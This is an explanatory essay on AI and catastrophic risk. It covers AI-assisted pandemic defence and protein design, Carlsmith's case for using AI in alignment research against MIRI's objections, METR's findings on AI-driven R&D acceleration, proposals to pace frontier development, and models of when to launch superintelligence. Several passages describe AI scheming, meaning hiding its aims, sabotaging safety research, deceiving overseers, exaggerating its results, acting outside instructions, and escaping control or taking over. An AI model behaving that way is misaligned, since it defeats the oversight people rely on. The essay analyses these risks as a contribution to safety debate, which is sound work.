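Once a pathogen is spreading, AI can help by sorting through huge amounts of genetic data, as in the wastewater example, but it needs accurate data to compare the samples with. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to fetch virus sequences from a public database that scientists use to monitor viruses and develop tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough. When the team gave the agents an ordinary program that retrieves the data the same way every time, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. An early-warning system should probably use AI to interpret samples and conventional software to retrieve the data.

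Detecting outbreaks early also requires people to collect samples. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) recommends early-warning systems for pathogens alongside stricter DNA screening, and another Belfer Center report calls American outbreak detection "too reactive". Even a prompt warning may achieve little until officials act on it. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news and health reports, picked up the unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but the Chinese authorities did not close the city until 23 January 2020.

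Testing has a similar bottleneck. Researchers in Berlin published a method for detecting the Covid virus in mid-January 2020, within days of seeing its genome. Many American laboratories still could not test patients for most of February, because the first kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave unreliable results. AI could have saved at most a few days of design, far less than the time lost to the faulty kits.

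### Designing drugs

AI has made its clearest gains in design. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein and blocking or activating it. For instance, a small protein that attaches firmly to the part a virus uses to enter human cells might prevent infection. Scientists call such a protein a binder and judge a design method partly by its hit rate, the share of its designs that bind in laboratory tests.

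Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. With almost no human guidance, the models chose where on each target the designs should attach, ran specialist design programs, improved the results and selected candidates. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (about 27%) bound, compared with 10–15% in typical projects of this kind. The models produced binders for 14 of the 15 targets, including a surface protein of the deadly Nipah virus. None of the 90 designs worked for the other target, a smooth bacterial protein that gives a binder little to grip.

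In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models had designed binding proteins for all five of its targets. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound, or 10.9%, and compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design program. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the binding regions of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

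The companies used different targets and tested different abilities, so the difference between 27% and 11% doesn't mean that Claude is better at biology. Claude operated the specialist programs that human designers already use. GPT-6.2 worked out the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing its own code, although specialist models then supplied the sequences and picked the candidates. The Anthropic result is more relevant to an emergency, when it wouldn't matter which program did the work. The OpenAI result is more surprising, because a general-purpose model came within a factor of two of a program built for the job.

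In both cases, people still had to make the proteins and test them. Anthropic says that laboratory validation takes weeks and that a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug. A protein that binds in a dish may still be toxic or break down before it reaches the lungs. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company blog, reports that no drug discovered by AI had received full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by August 2026.

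### The disputed enzyme discovery

Amodei's larger claim is about fundamental discoveries like CRISPR. In September 2026 his company announced something close to one, an enzyme system whose function nobody yet knew. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the find to Claude agents with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

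Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the reported discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

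If Claude found the enzymes independently, it matched a specialist team's unpublished work in less than a day, which would support Amodei's argument. The episode is much weaker evidence if the Copenhagen research influenced the search. CRISPR was also first reported as just an odd pattern in some DNA, decades before it became a useful tool.

### Trials, factories and delivery

Covid showed that design can be a small part of the total delay. Moderna and its government partners finalised their vaccine's sequence by 13 January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. Amodei thinks the nine months from first dose to authorisation could have been about two.

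He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. A drug that extends life by a few weeks needs a huge study to distinguish its effect from chance, while the benefit of a very effective one becomes clear quickly. Better drug design could therefore shorten trials. But a vaccine trial also has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people and waited for 170 cases of Covid, of which 162 were in the placebo group. AI forecasts could help researchers choose places where the virus is about to spread, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers to catch it.

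Testing a vaccine's safety also takes many volunteers. Researchers must vaccinate about 30,000 people, and then wait, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. Companies could ask AI to write the trial plan and deal with the regulator, but R&D World reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, advises them against letting Claude do so with no person involved. That seems sensible when a mistake could injure thousands of healthy volunteers.

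Manufacturers of mRNA vaccines can switch a factory to a new virus fairly easily, since mainly the genetic sequence changes. They still need raw materials, sterile equipment for filling vials and time to check each batch. AI can help them plan supplies and catch faults, but it can't make up for a lack of factories, so governments would have to pay for spare capacity before the emergency.

Amodei is less confident about getting treatments to everyone than about inventing them. He mentions corruption, weak institutions, suspicion of treatments that work, and the income gap between sub-Saharan Africa (about $2,000 per person) and the United States ($75,000). At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

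### How much time faster design would save

Suppose AI halves the time needed to design a vaccine and changes nothing else. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design and laboratory tests | 60 days | 30 days |
| Trials and approval | 180 days | 180 days |
| Manufacture | 90 days | 90 days |
| Delivery | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 360 days | 330 days |

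About 92% of the delay remains. If design takes up a fraction *f* of the delay and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the fraction that remains is 1 − *f* + *f*/*s*. Here *f* is one sixth, so even instant design would leave 300 days, or 83% of the delay.

Those 30 days could still matter a great deal. If masks and closures had slowed the outbreak so that infections doubled once a month, half as many people would have been infected by the time a vaccine arrived if it came a month earlier. But the virus in the wastewater example doubled every three days. Unchecked, it would spread from one person to eight billion in 33 doublings, or 99 days, although in practice growth slows as a virus runs out of people to infect. At that speed, a vaccine would come far too late whether it arrived on day 330 or day 360.

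The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. That would require doing much of the work in advance, such as testing a vaccine against each major family of viruses and keeping factories ready to adapt it. AI is most useful before a threat appears, because scientists then have years to use its discoveries.

### Why attackers gain too

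Research on how a virus spreads shows doctors what to block, but it may also help someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Chatbots could let more people attempt an attack, as Ord warned, while specialist design tools could make the worst possible attack more harmful.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that such attacks are rare partly because someone able to carry one out, such as a person with a doctorate in molecular biology, usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. An angry loner may have the motive but lacks the skill and discipline. AI that guided such an amateur step by step could supply the missing ability. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three of the company's new models in its "High"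 category for biological and chemical risk and described added safeguards.

David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term survival, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that few people want to commit mass murder and that most people are "busy". Amodei takes a version of this objection seriously because a biological attack might take months of patient work, would probably endanger the attacker and could not easily target a chosen enemy. He thinks attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across several years and millions of potential attackers.

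He is mostly describing attacks that kill millions, not extinction. To kill everyone, a virus would have to reach isolated islands, submarines and people who had sealed themselves indoors. The essay mentions one danger that could be worse, "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Natural defences might not recognise these organisms or break them down. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could be possible within one to a few decades, though they are very uncertain about the effects. Vaccines might be little help, so the best protection is probably an agreement not to make mirror organisms.

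### What would favour defence

The limits that Amodei listed in 2024 hold back attackers less than defenders. Both have to wait for cells to grow and get experiments to work. But an attacker needs no clinical trials or regulatory approval, and no delivery network, because the disease spreads by itself. Defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. This is why Amodei wants to rely mainly on preventing attacks for now, and expects only limited success from defence after an outbreak starts.

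That is compatible with his much more optimistic-sounding forecast, 15 months earlier, that AI would help prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease. The earlier forecast was about natural diseases and assumed scientists would have 5 to 10 years, whereas they might have a few months in an engineered outbreak.

The most useful defences are therefore those that are in place before an outbreak and work against any pathogen. Good masks, air filters and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect the air with ultraviolet light, can reduce the spread of an airborne virus that nobody has identified. They also hardly help attackers, as Ord noted of clean air. AI might help engineers make them cheaper, but most of the work is paying for them and installing them in schools, offices and hospitals.

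The balance also depends on who can use the most capable models. In August 2026 Anthropic blocked general users of Claude Fable 5, then one of its most advanced models, from using it for protein design, because this capability could help people make weapons as well as drugs. Such a block also slows down vaccine designers, so the company planned an access programme for scientists. Somebody then has to decide which laboratories qualify, and a small institute in a poor country may find it harder to prove its good intentions than a large drug company would.

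Safeguards also cost money. Anthropic's filters for detecting requests about biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some models, according to Amodei. Any company can save that money by switching its filters off, and its rivals may then feel pressure to do the same. Amodei expects governments will eventually have to require such protections.

Several imperfect barriers can add up to a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that AI safeguards stop 90% of attempted attacks, DNA screening stops 90% of the rest, and a rapid response contains 90% of the outbreaks that follow. Only one attempt in a thousand would then cause a catastrophe. This assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is optimistic, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely than average to get past the next.

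### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Natural hazards are easier to defend against in one respect, because no opponent learns from the defences. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. AI can search telescope images for undiscovered asteroids, which would give engineers more time to prepare a deflection. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, but AI could help scientists interpret warning signs and help governments plan food supplies for the dark, cold years that might follow an eruption.

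These natural hazards are also far less likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Ord estimates the annual risk at about one in a million for all natural hazards together and roughly 1 in 3,000 for engineered pandemics. If AI halved both risks, it would remove a 1 in 60 chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over a century, but only a 1 in 20,000 chance from natural hazards. On the same figures, waiting ten years for safer AI would add about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a natural catastrophe, so natural hazards are a very small reason to hurry.

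## Can AI be used to make AI itself safe, and must development slow for that?

The risk from unaligned AI, the largest in Ord's table, is a reason to delay AI development, and natural hazards are little reason to hurry it. Delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, and AI might do much of that work. *AI for AI safety*, a March 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that people should try very hard to use AI this way. Carlsmith's main worry is that once AI does most of the research that makes AI more capable, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up without its help.

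### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith names three "security factors" that affect whether people can build advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to make more capable systems safe. Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous the next step in AI development would be. Capability restraint means slowing or limiting the growth of AI abilities when that step is too dangerous.

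AI could strengthen all three. It could carry out alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI pursue what people intend, and repair insecure software before a rogue system exploits it. It could test AI systems for dangerous abilities, or help rival governments verify a treaty, as the inspector Forethought imagines would.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is already safe to improve the security factors, which lets them safely use somewhat more capable AI, and so on. People lose control if the most capable AI outgrows their ability to make it safe.

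A made-up scale shows how the loops interact. Suppose the most capable AI scores 100, and developers know how to make systems safe up to a score of 130. While humans do the research, both numbers rise by 10 points a year and the margin stays at 30. Suppose AI then triples the speed of capabilities research but does nothing for safety research. The margin shrinks by 20 points a year and disappears in 18 months. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the margin would last three years. If people instead halved the new speed of capabilities research, it would last six years. Doing both would make the margin grow by 5 points a year.

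A commenter on the essay objected that every developer has its own pair of numbers, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith agrees that he simplified. The objection matters because a careful company with a margin of 50 can't protect anyone from a rival with no margin left.

### When to use a limited delay

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage of development when AI is capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get it to do the work, but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better computer security and closer monitoring would therefore extend the sweet spot, and AI could help with both.

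If people can hold AI back for only a limited time, Carlsmith sees a good case for doing so when AI can do much of the safety work but can't yet take over. Humans would have to do most of that work themselves during an earlier pause. If they paused later, they would be working with systems that could take over, and would have to rely on those systems not being motivated to.

Suppose governments can delay development for 12 months in total, and that AI makes safety researchers 10% more productive today but five times as productive in the sweet spot. Using the 12 months today would produce as much research as about 13 months of work without AI's help, while using them in the sweet spot would produce as much as 60 months.

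This assumes that a month of delay used today is a month lost later, which Carlsmith doubts. An early pause could give governments practice in working together, establish inspections and make later restraint politically easier. If governments could pause for six months today and still manage the full 12 months later, they would lose nothing by starting early. Carlsmith also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to develop AI quickly and slow down only just before disaster. By then, the companies may have too much momentum to stop.

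There may also be no period when AI can transform safety research but can't yet take over. If there is one, it might last only a few weeks, or people might not notice they are in it. The timing may also differ between tasks, so AI might be able to help negotiate a treaty well before it could do good alignment research.

### The case for people going first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects the whole approach. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers wrote that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares explain why they wouldn't rely on AI to find better methods.

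Some critics of using AI to align AI think that solving alignment requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI that could supply this understanding would also be clever enough to deceive the people using it, so they would have to trust it before it had done the work that might make it trustworthy. Connor Leahy and his co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error".

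Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that researchers could tell a correct solution from a mistaken one or a deliberate trap. If developers kept rejecting the AI's plans until they saw no flaws in one, that plan might only have flaws that were harder to see. If reviewers miss the flaw in one bad plan out of five, and the AI submits ten bad plans, the chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

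They also expect companies to handle warning signs badly. If a young AI said it would one day betray its makers, they think the company might blame alarmist writing in the training data and train the AI to stop saying so.

MIRI would rather governments prevented anyone from building superintelligence for now. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders hoped in early 2024 that people would first find ways to make humans more intelligent, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to these enhanced humans. That would probably take a long time, so governments might have to maintain a worldwide pause for many years.

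### Starting with research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith replies that people can aim first for an AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, rather than begin by asking a superintelligence for help. Such an AI could work much faster than people and in many copies. It should also be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks humans could align a superintelligence by themselves should think they could build this first. The argument won't persuade MIRI, which doubts that today's humans could do either.

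The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can judge the AI's work, and Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are much easier to judge than others. The easiest work to judge has a numerical score, such as how often a model cheats on a programming test. Experimental science is harder because researchers must also decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. But they have a good record of answering these questions in physics and biology, where they can make predictions and run further experiments.

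He calls the hardest kind "conceptual" research. Experts can't check it by experiment or formal proof before they have to rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it. They have often disagreed for a very long time about philosophy, politics and the future.

Suppose an AI proposes a way to detect hidden aims in other AI systems. Researchers could test the method without trusting the AI that proposed it, by training 100 small models, giving 50 a hidden aim and seeing which ones the method picks out. Now suppose the AI argues that a system that has passed every test will still behave well once it is powerful enough to take over. Researchers can test parts of this argument on weaker systems, but the first full test would come when a failure might be irreversible.

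Conceptual work is also harder to accept from an AI than from a colleague. People usually have some evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, but with an AI they may have little beyond the argument itself. Studies of human overseers also give reason to doubt that people check machine output carefully.

Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use a huge amount of it to find better ways of checking other research. Researchers might divide a long argument into small steps, have AI systems debate it, or examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. They could try these methods on questions with known answers before using them on questions without, but a method that works on the first kind may fail on the second.

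All of this is harder if the AI is scheming, which researchers define as hiding its true aims as part of a plan to gain power. A scheming AI might do excellent work on capabilities while secretly sabotaging safety research. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs that were good at research wouldn't be either. If they were, he would prefer another plan, but as a temporary last resort, people might give them only work that humans could check very thoroughly, while preventing them from escaping or manipulating anyone. That would be safer with experimental work than with conceptual work.

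Carlsmith's reply seems convincing for the large amount of alignment research that resembles ordinary science, but MIRI's objection remains strong for questions that experiments can't settle. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances, though he expects people to need them on the way to superintelligence. Even for that first system, someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole justifies trusting it, and he accepts that this judgement is partly conceptual.

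### What AI researchers could do in 2026

By late 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up the development of more capable AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined private company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

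METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is roughly 1.7). They now forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI.

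Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate matters for risk evaluation because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR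 agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A threshold is much less useful as a warning if experts are still arguing about it months after a model may have crossed it.

In a separate METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the "time horizons" of publicly available models. A time horizon is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons on largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

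The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These two results bear most directly on safety research, because designing tests is part of risk evaluation and weighing arguments is most of conceptual alignment work. However, they cover only a few tasks, and METR found that models were also improving on work that is hard to score.

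Training methods help explain the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Exaggerated claims are also harder to catch when there is no score to compare them with. If an AI reports that its new training method makes models 20% better when the true gain is 2%, researchers can rerun the training and measure the gain. They would have no such measurement for checking an AI's argument that a future system will be safe.

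The models' weak judgement fits one of Carlsmith's practical worries, that AI will become good at capabilities research well before it becomes good at the safety research people most need. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup is for capabilities at one company, and safety research there may have sped up by more or less. If it sped up by less, people will need another way to gain time.

### Building the brakes

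Several groups tried in 2026 to give people more control over the speed of AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The letter calls for the means to slow down, which people could support without having decided to use them. In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but says he speaks only for himself, calls this "building the brakes". He argues that anyone who accepts that there are realistic scenarios where humanity needs more time to survive, but opposes every way of getting it, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. Delay also has drawbacks, which formal models of the best launch date are designed to weigh, but Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would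 probably take several extra years.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models provide excellent evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Carlsmith's terms, Amodei thinks AI is now in or near the sweet spot.

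His two reasons for acting now are that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that recent systems have acted outside their instructions.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach a mutually verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

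In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on these ideas. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he thinks would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

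The proposed wait is short compared with the year or two he hoped for in September. A company would need four 90-day waits, or six 60-day waits, to add about a year, and the real delay would be smaller if it did other useful research during the waits. Time horizons double in about 110 days at METR's estimated rate, so a single wait is shorter than one doubling. A wait that short might give evaluators time to find an obvious problem, but hardly enough time to solve a difficult one.

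### Who sets the pace

Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to the September essay. The more detailed November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

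Sacks has a point, because a large company can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a small one, and a limit on the pace of development may help the leader stay ahead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage. But his outline targets the most advanced developers, so most start-ups might avoid its main costs. And if AI is speeding up its own development, people may need a limit even if Anthropic profits from it.

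In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

Amodei does ask for laws, so he and Karpf disagree less about regulation than about how much influence the companies being regulated should have. METR's experience gives Karpf's argument some support, because METR had unusual access but still needed Anthropic's permission to publish its most important evidence. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for refusing, but the public could not judge them. A government inspector who could see everything and report in confidence to a regulator would reduce this problem.

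Carlsmith would go further than requiring a waiting period. He finds it reasonable for governments to demand safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards. The company would have to meet the standards again at each new level of capability. This would give society more control over development than a fixed waiting period, but it requires a certifier able to judge the evidence, including the parts that experiments can't settle.

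### Slowing down when a rival may not

National rules can't stop a developer in another country. But Carlsmith argues that rival countries may have better reasons to cooperate than a standard arms race suggests. In the simple race between two companies described earlier, each did better by racing, whatever the other did, but a high enough risk of extinction can change that.

In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, because your country winning would be somewhat safer and you would prefer a world it led. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

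Suppose you value a world you lead at 100, a world your rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. If both countries go slowly and survive, the outcome is halfway between the two worlds, worth 70. Going slowly together is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, while rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Holding back would be better as long as you valued a world led by your rival at more than about 11. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

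Trust matters a great deal in such a game, because a government that assumes its rival will cheat may start the race it fears. The model also requires both sides to believe in the danger. A government that put the risk of extinction at 1% would probably rush no matter what its rival did.

Governments could monitor the development of advanced AI by counting chips, because it takes huge numbers of specialised chips and few companies are involved in supplying them. They would find it much harder to monitor research on better algorithms, which might eventually let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

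Restraint can also create dangers. An international body strong enough to stop any AI project might gain far too much power, and a treaty that only democracies obeyed could let an authoritarian state take the lead. If a pause collapsed, advances that had built up during it might arrive all at once. Carlsmith still wants people to be able to slow AI down, but he accepts that these dangers could make some plans for restraint worse than going ahead despite a significant risk of misalignment.

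## When is it worth accepting AI's own risk for the protection it offers?

Delaying superintelligence allows more time for safety research but prolongs exposure to other dangers. Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate the best time to launch it. Their results range from within months to several decades away, depending mostly on whose lives count and how quickly research makes AI safer.

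### When future generations count

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that, for someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible, avoiding extinction matters far more than settling space quickly. While humanity stays on Earth, other stars burn energy that could support an enormous number of lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it.

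If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would gain about as much. Bostrom (2026) recalls in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

That condition is hard to meet because waiting is dangerous too. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A longtermist would therefore compare how much safer each year of waiting makes the launch with how much risk that year adds.

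### How long to wait

Binder published a simple model of this trade-off in 2021. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other extinction risk, that a misaligned one would kill everyone, and that people care only about reaching the good outcome. Let *d* be the yearly background risk and *p* the chance that a launch succeeds. Humanity survives until year *t* with probability e^(−*dt*), so its overall chance of a good outcome is

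*W* = e^(−*dt*) × *p*.

Waiting raises *p* at a rate *p*′, but it also removes a fraction *d* of the chance humanity already has. The rate of change of *W* is e^(−*dt*) × (*p*′ − *dp*), which is positive when

*p*′/*p* > *d*.

If a year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, then waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk over that year exceeds about 2.5%.

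Now let the launch risk, 1 − *p*, fall exponentially at a rate *r*. Then *p*′ = *r*(1 − *p*), and setting *p*′/*p* equal to *d* gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

launch risk = *d*/(*d* + *r*).

With *d* = 0.1% and *r* = 10%, this threshold is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes ln(0.2/0.0099)/0.1, or about 30 years, to fall to that level. The value of *d* is based on Ord's estimates for all risks except AI, which add up to roughly 9% a century, or close to 0.1% a year.

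In this example, launching immediately would give humanity an 80% chance of a good outcome. Waiting 30 years raises that chance to 96%, but waiting 60 years gives 94%. Launching 30 years too late therefore lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points, compared with 16 for launching 30 years too early.

The best date depends heavily on the inputs, as these illustrative cases show. All start from a launch risk of 20%.

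| Background risk per year (*d*) | Rate at which launch risk falls (*r*) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | None |

If safety progress is somewhat slower, the best wait before launch is longer, because the work takes more time. But if progress is slow enough, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch immediately. Waiting forever is never best in the model, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone.

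The second row also describes a government that fears for its own survival. Such a government might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%, even though humanity's risk of extinction is only 0.1%. It would then launch after 8 years at a 9% risk, although the rest of the world would be better off if it waited another 22 years. Binder noticed that this could make sharing safety research dangerous. If a new technique cut the launch risk from 15% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, even though 8% is still far too high for humanity as a whole.

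McAleese (2022) made a similar comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using different guesses. He put the risk from launching a superintelligence in 2022 at 50% and assumed that research would lower it by about one percentage point a year, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it adds less than about one percentage point to the total risk from everything else.

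Binder's rule favors waiting even longer. At a launch risk of 50%, a gain of one percentage point a year raises the chance of success by a proportional 2%, so waiting is worthwhile while the background risk is below 2% a year. The rules differ because a plague that kills everyone before a launch removes only a 50% chance of success. With a background risk near 0.1% a year, continued gains of one percentage point a year would justify waiting nearly the whole 50 years. McAleese adds that the launch itself could become more dangerous during a delay, for instance if war broke out.

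### Adding human control to the calculation

Binder's model has only two outcomes, so it can't represent a launch that keeps everyone alive but leaves them with no say over their future. An extension that Binder did not make, and that the other papers discussed here do not contain, adds this possibility. Let *m* be the fraction of the future's value that survives any loss of human control after a successful launch. If *m* is 1, nothing of value is lost. If *m* is 0, the loss of control is as bad as extinction. People now want to maximise

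*W* = e^(−*dt*) × *p* × *m*,

and the best launch date is when

*p*′/*p* + *m*′/*m* = *d*.

A serious loss of control may not change the best launch date. If *m* is 0.6 whenever people launch, the future loses 40% of its value whatever the date, and the best wait is still 30 years. Control affects the best date only if waiting changes *m*, and it is a reason to wait only if waiting raises *m*.

Waiting might still be worthwhile after engineers had made the AI perfectly safe, because governments could use the time to write laws about who may direct a superintelligence and to learn how to correct it. If that work raised *m* by 1% of its current value each year, it would justify waiting at a background risk of 0.1%. People would stop waiting only when the yearly improvement in *m* had fallen to 0.1%.

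But if people gradually give up their influence to weaker AI systems while they wait, *m* may fall. A fall of 0.5% a year has the same effect as adding 0.5 percentage points to the background risk. The best wait in the main example then drops from 30 years to about 13, when the risk from launching is nearly 6%. A delay that protects people from a misaligned superintelligence may therefore do little good if they become dependent on existing AI in the meantime.

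The extension keeps Binder's assumption that a world without superintelligence is eventually doomed. If people could make such a world safe, they would also have to decide whether to launch at all, and the size of *m* would matter even if it never changed. Suppose a safe world without superintelligence had half the value of the best future. A launch with a 99% chance of success and an *m* of 0.4 would be worth only about 0.4, so people should decline it.

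### If only people now alive count

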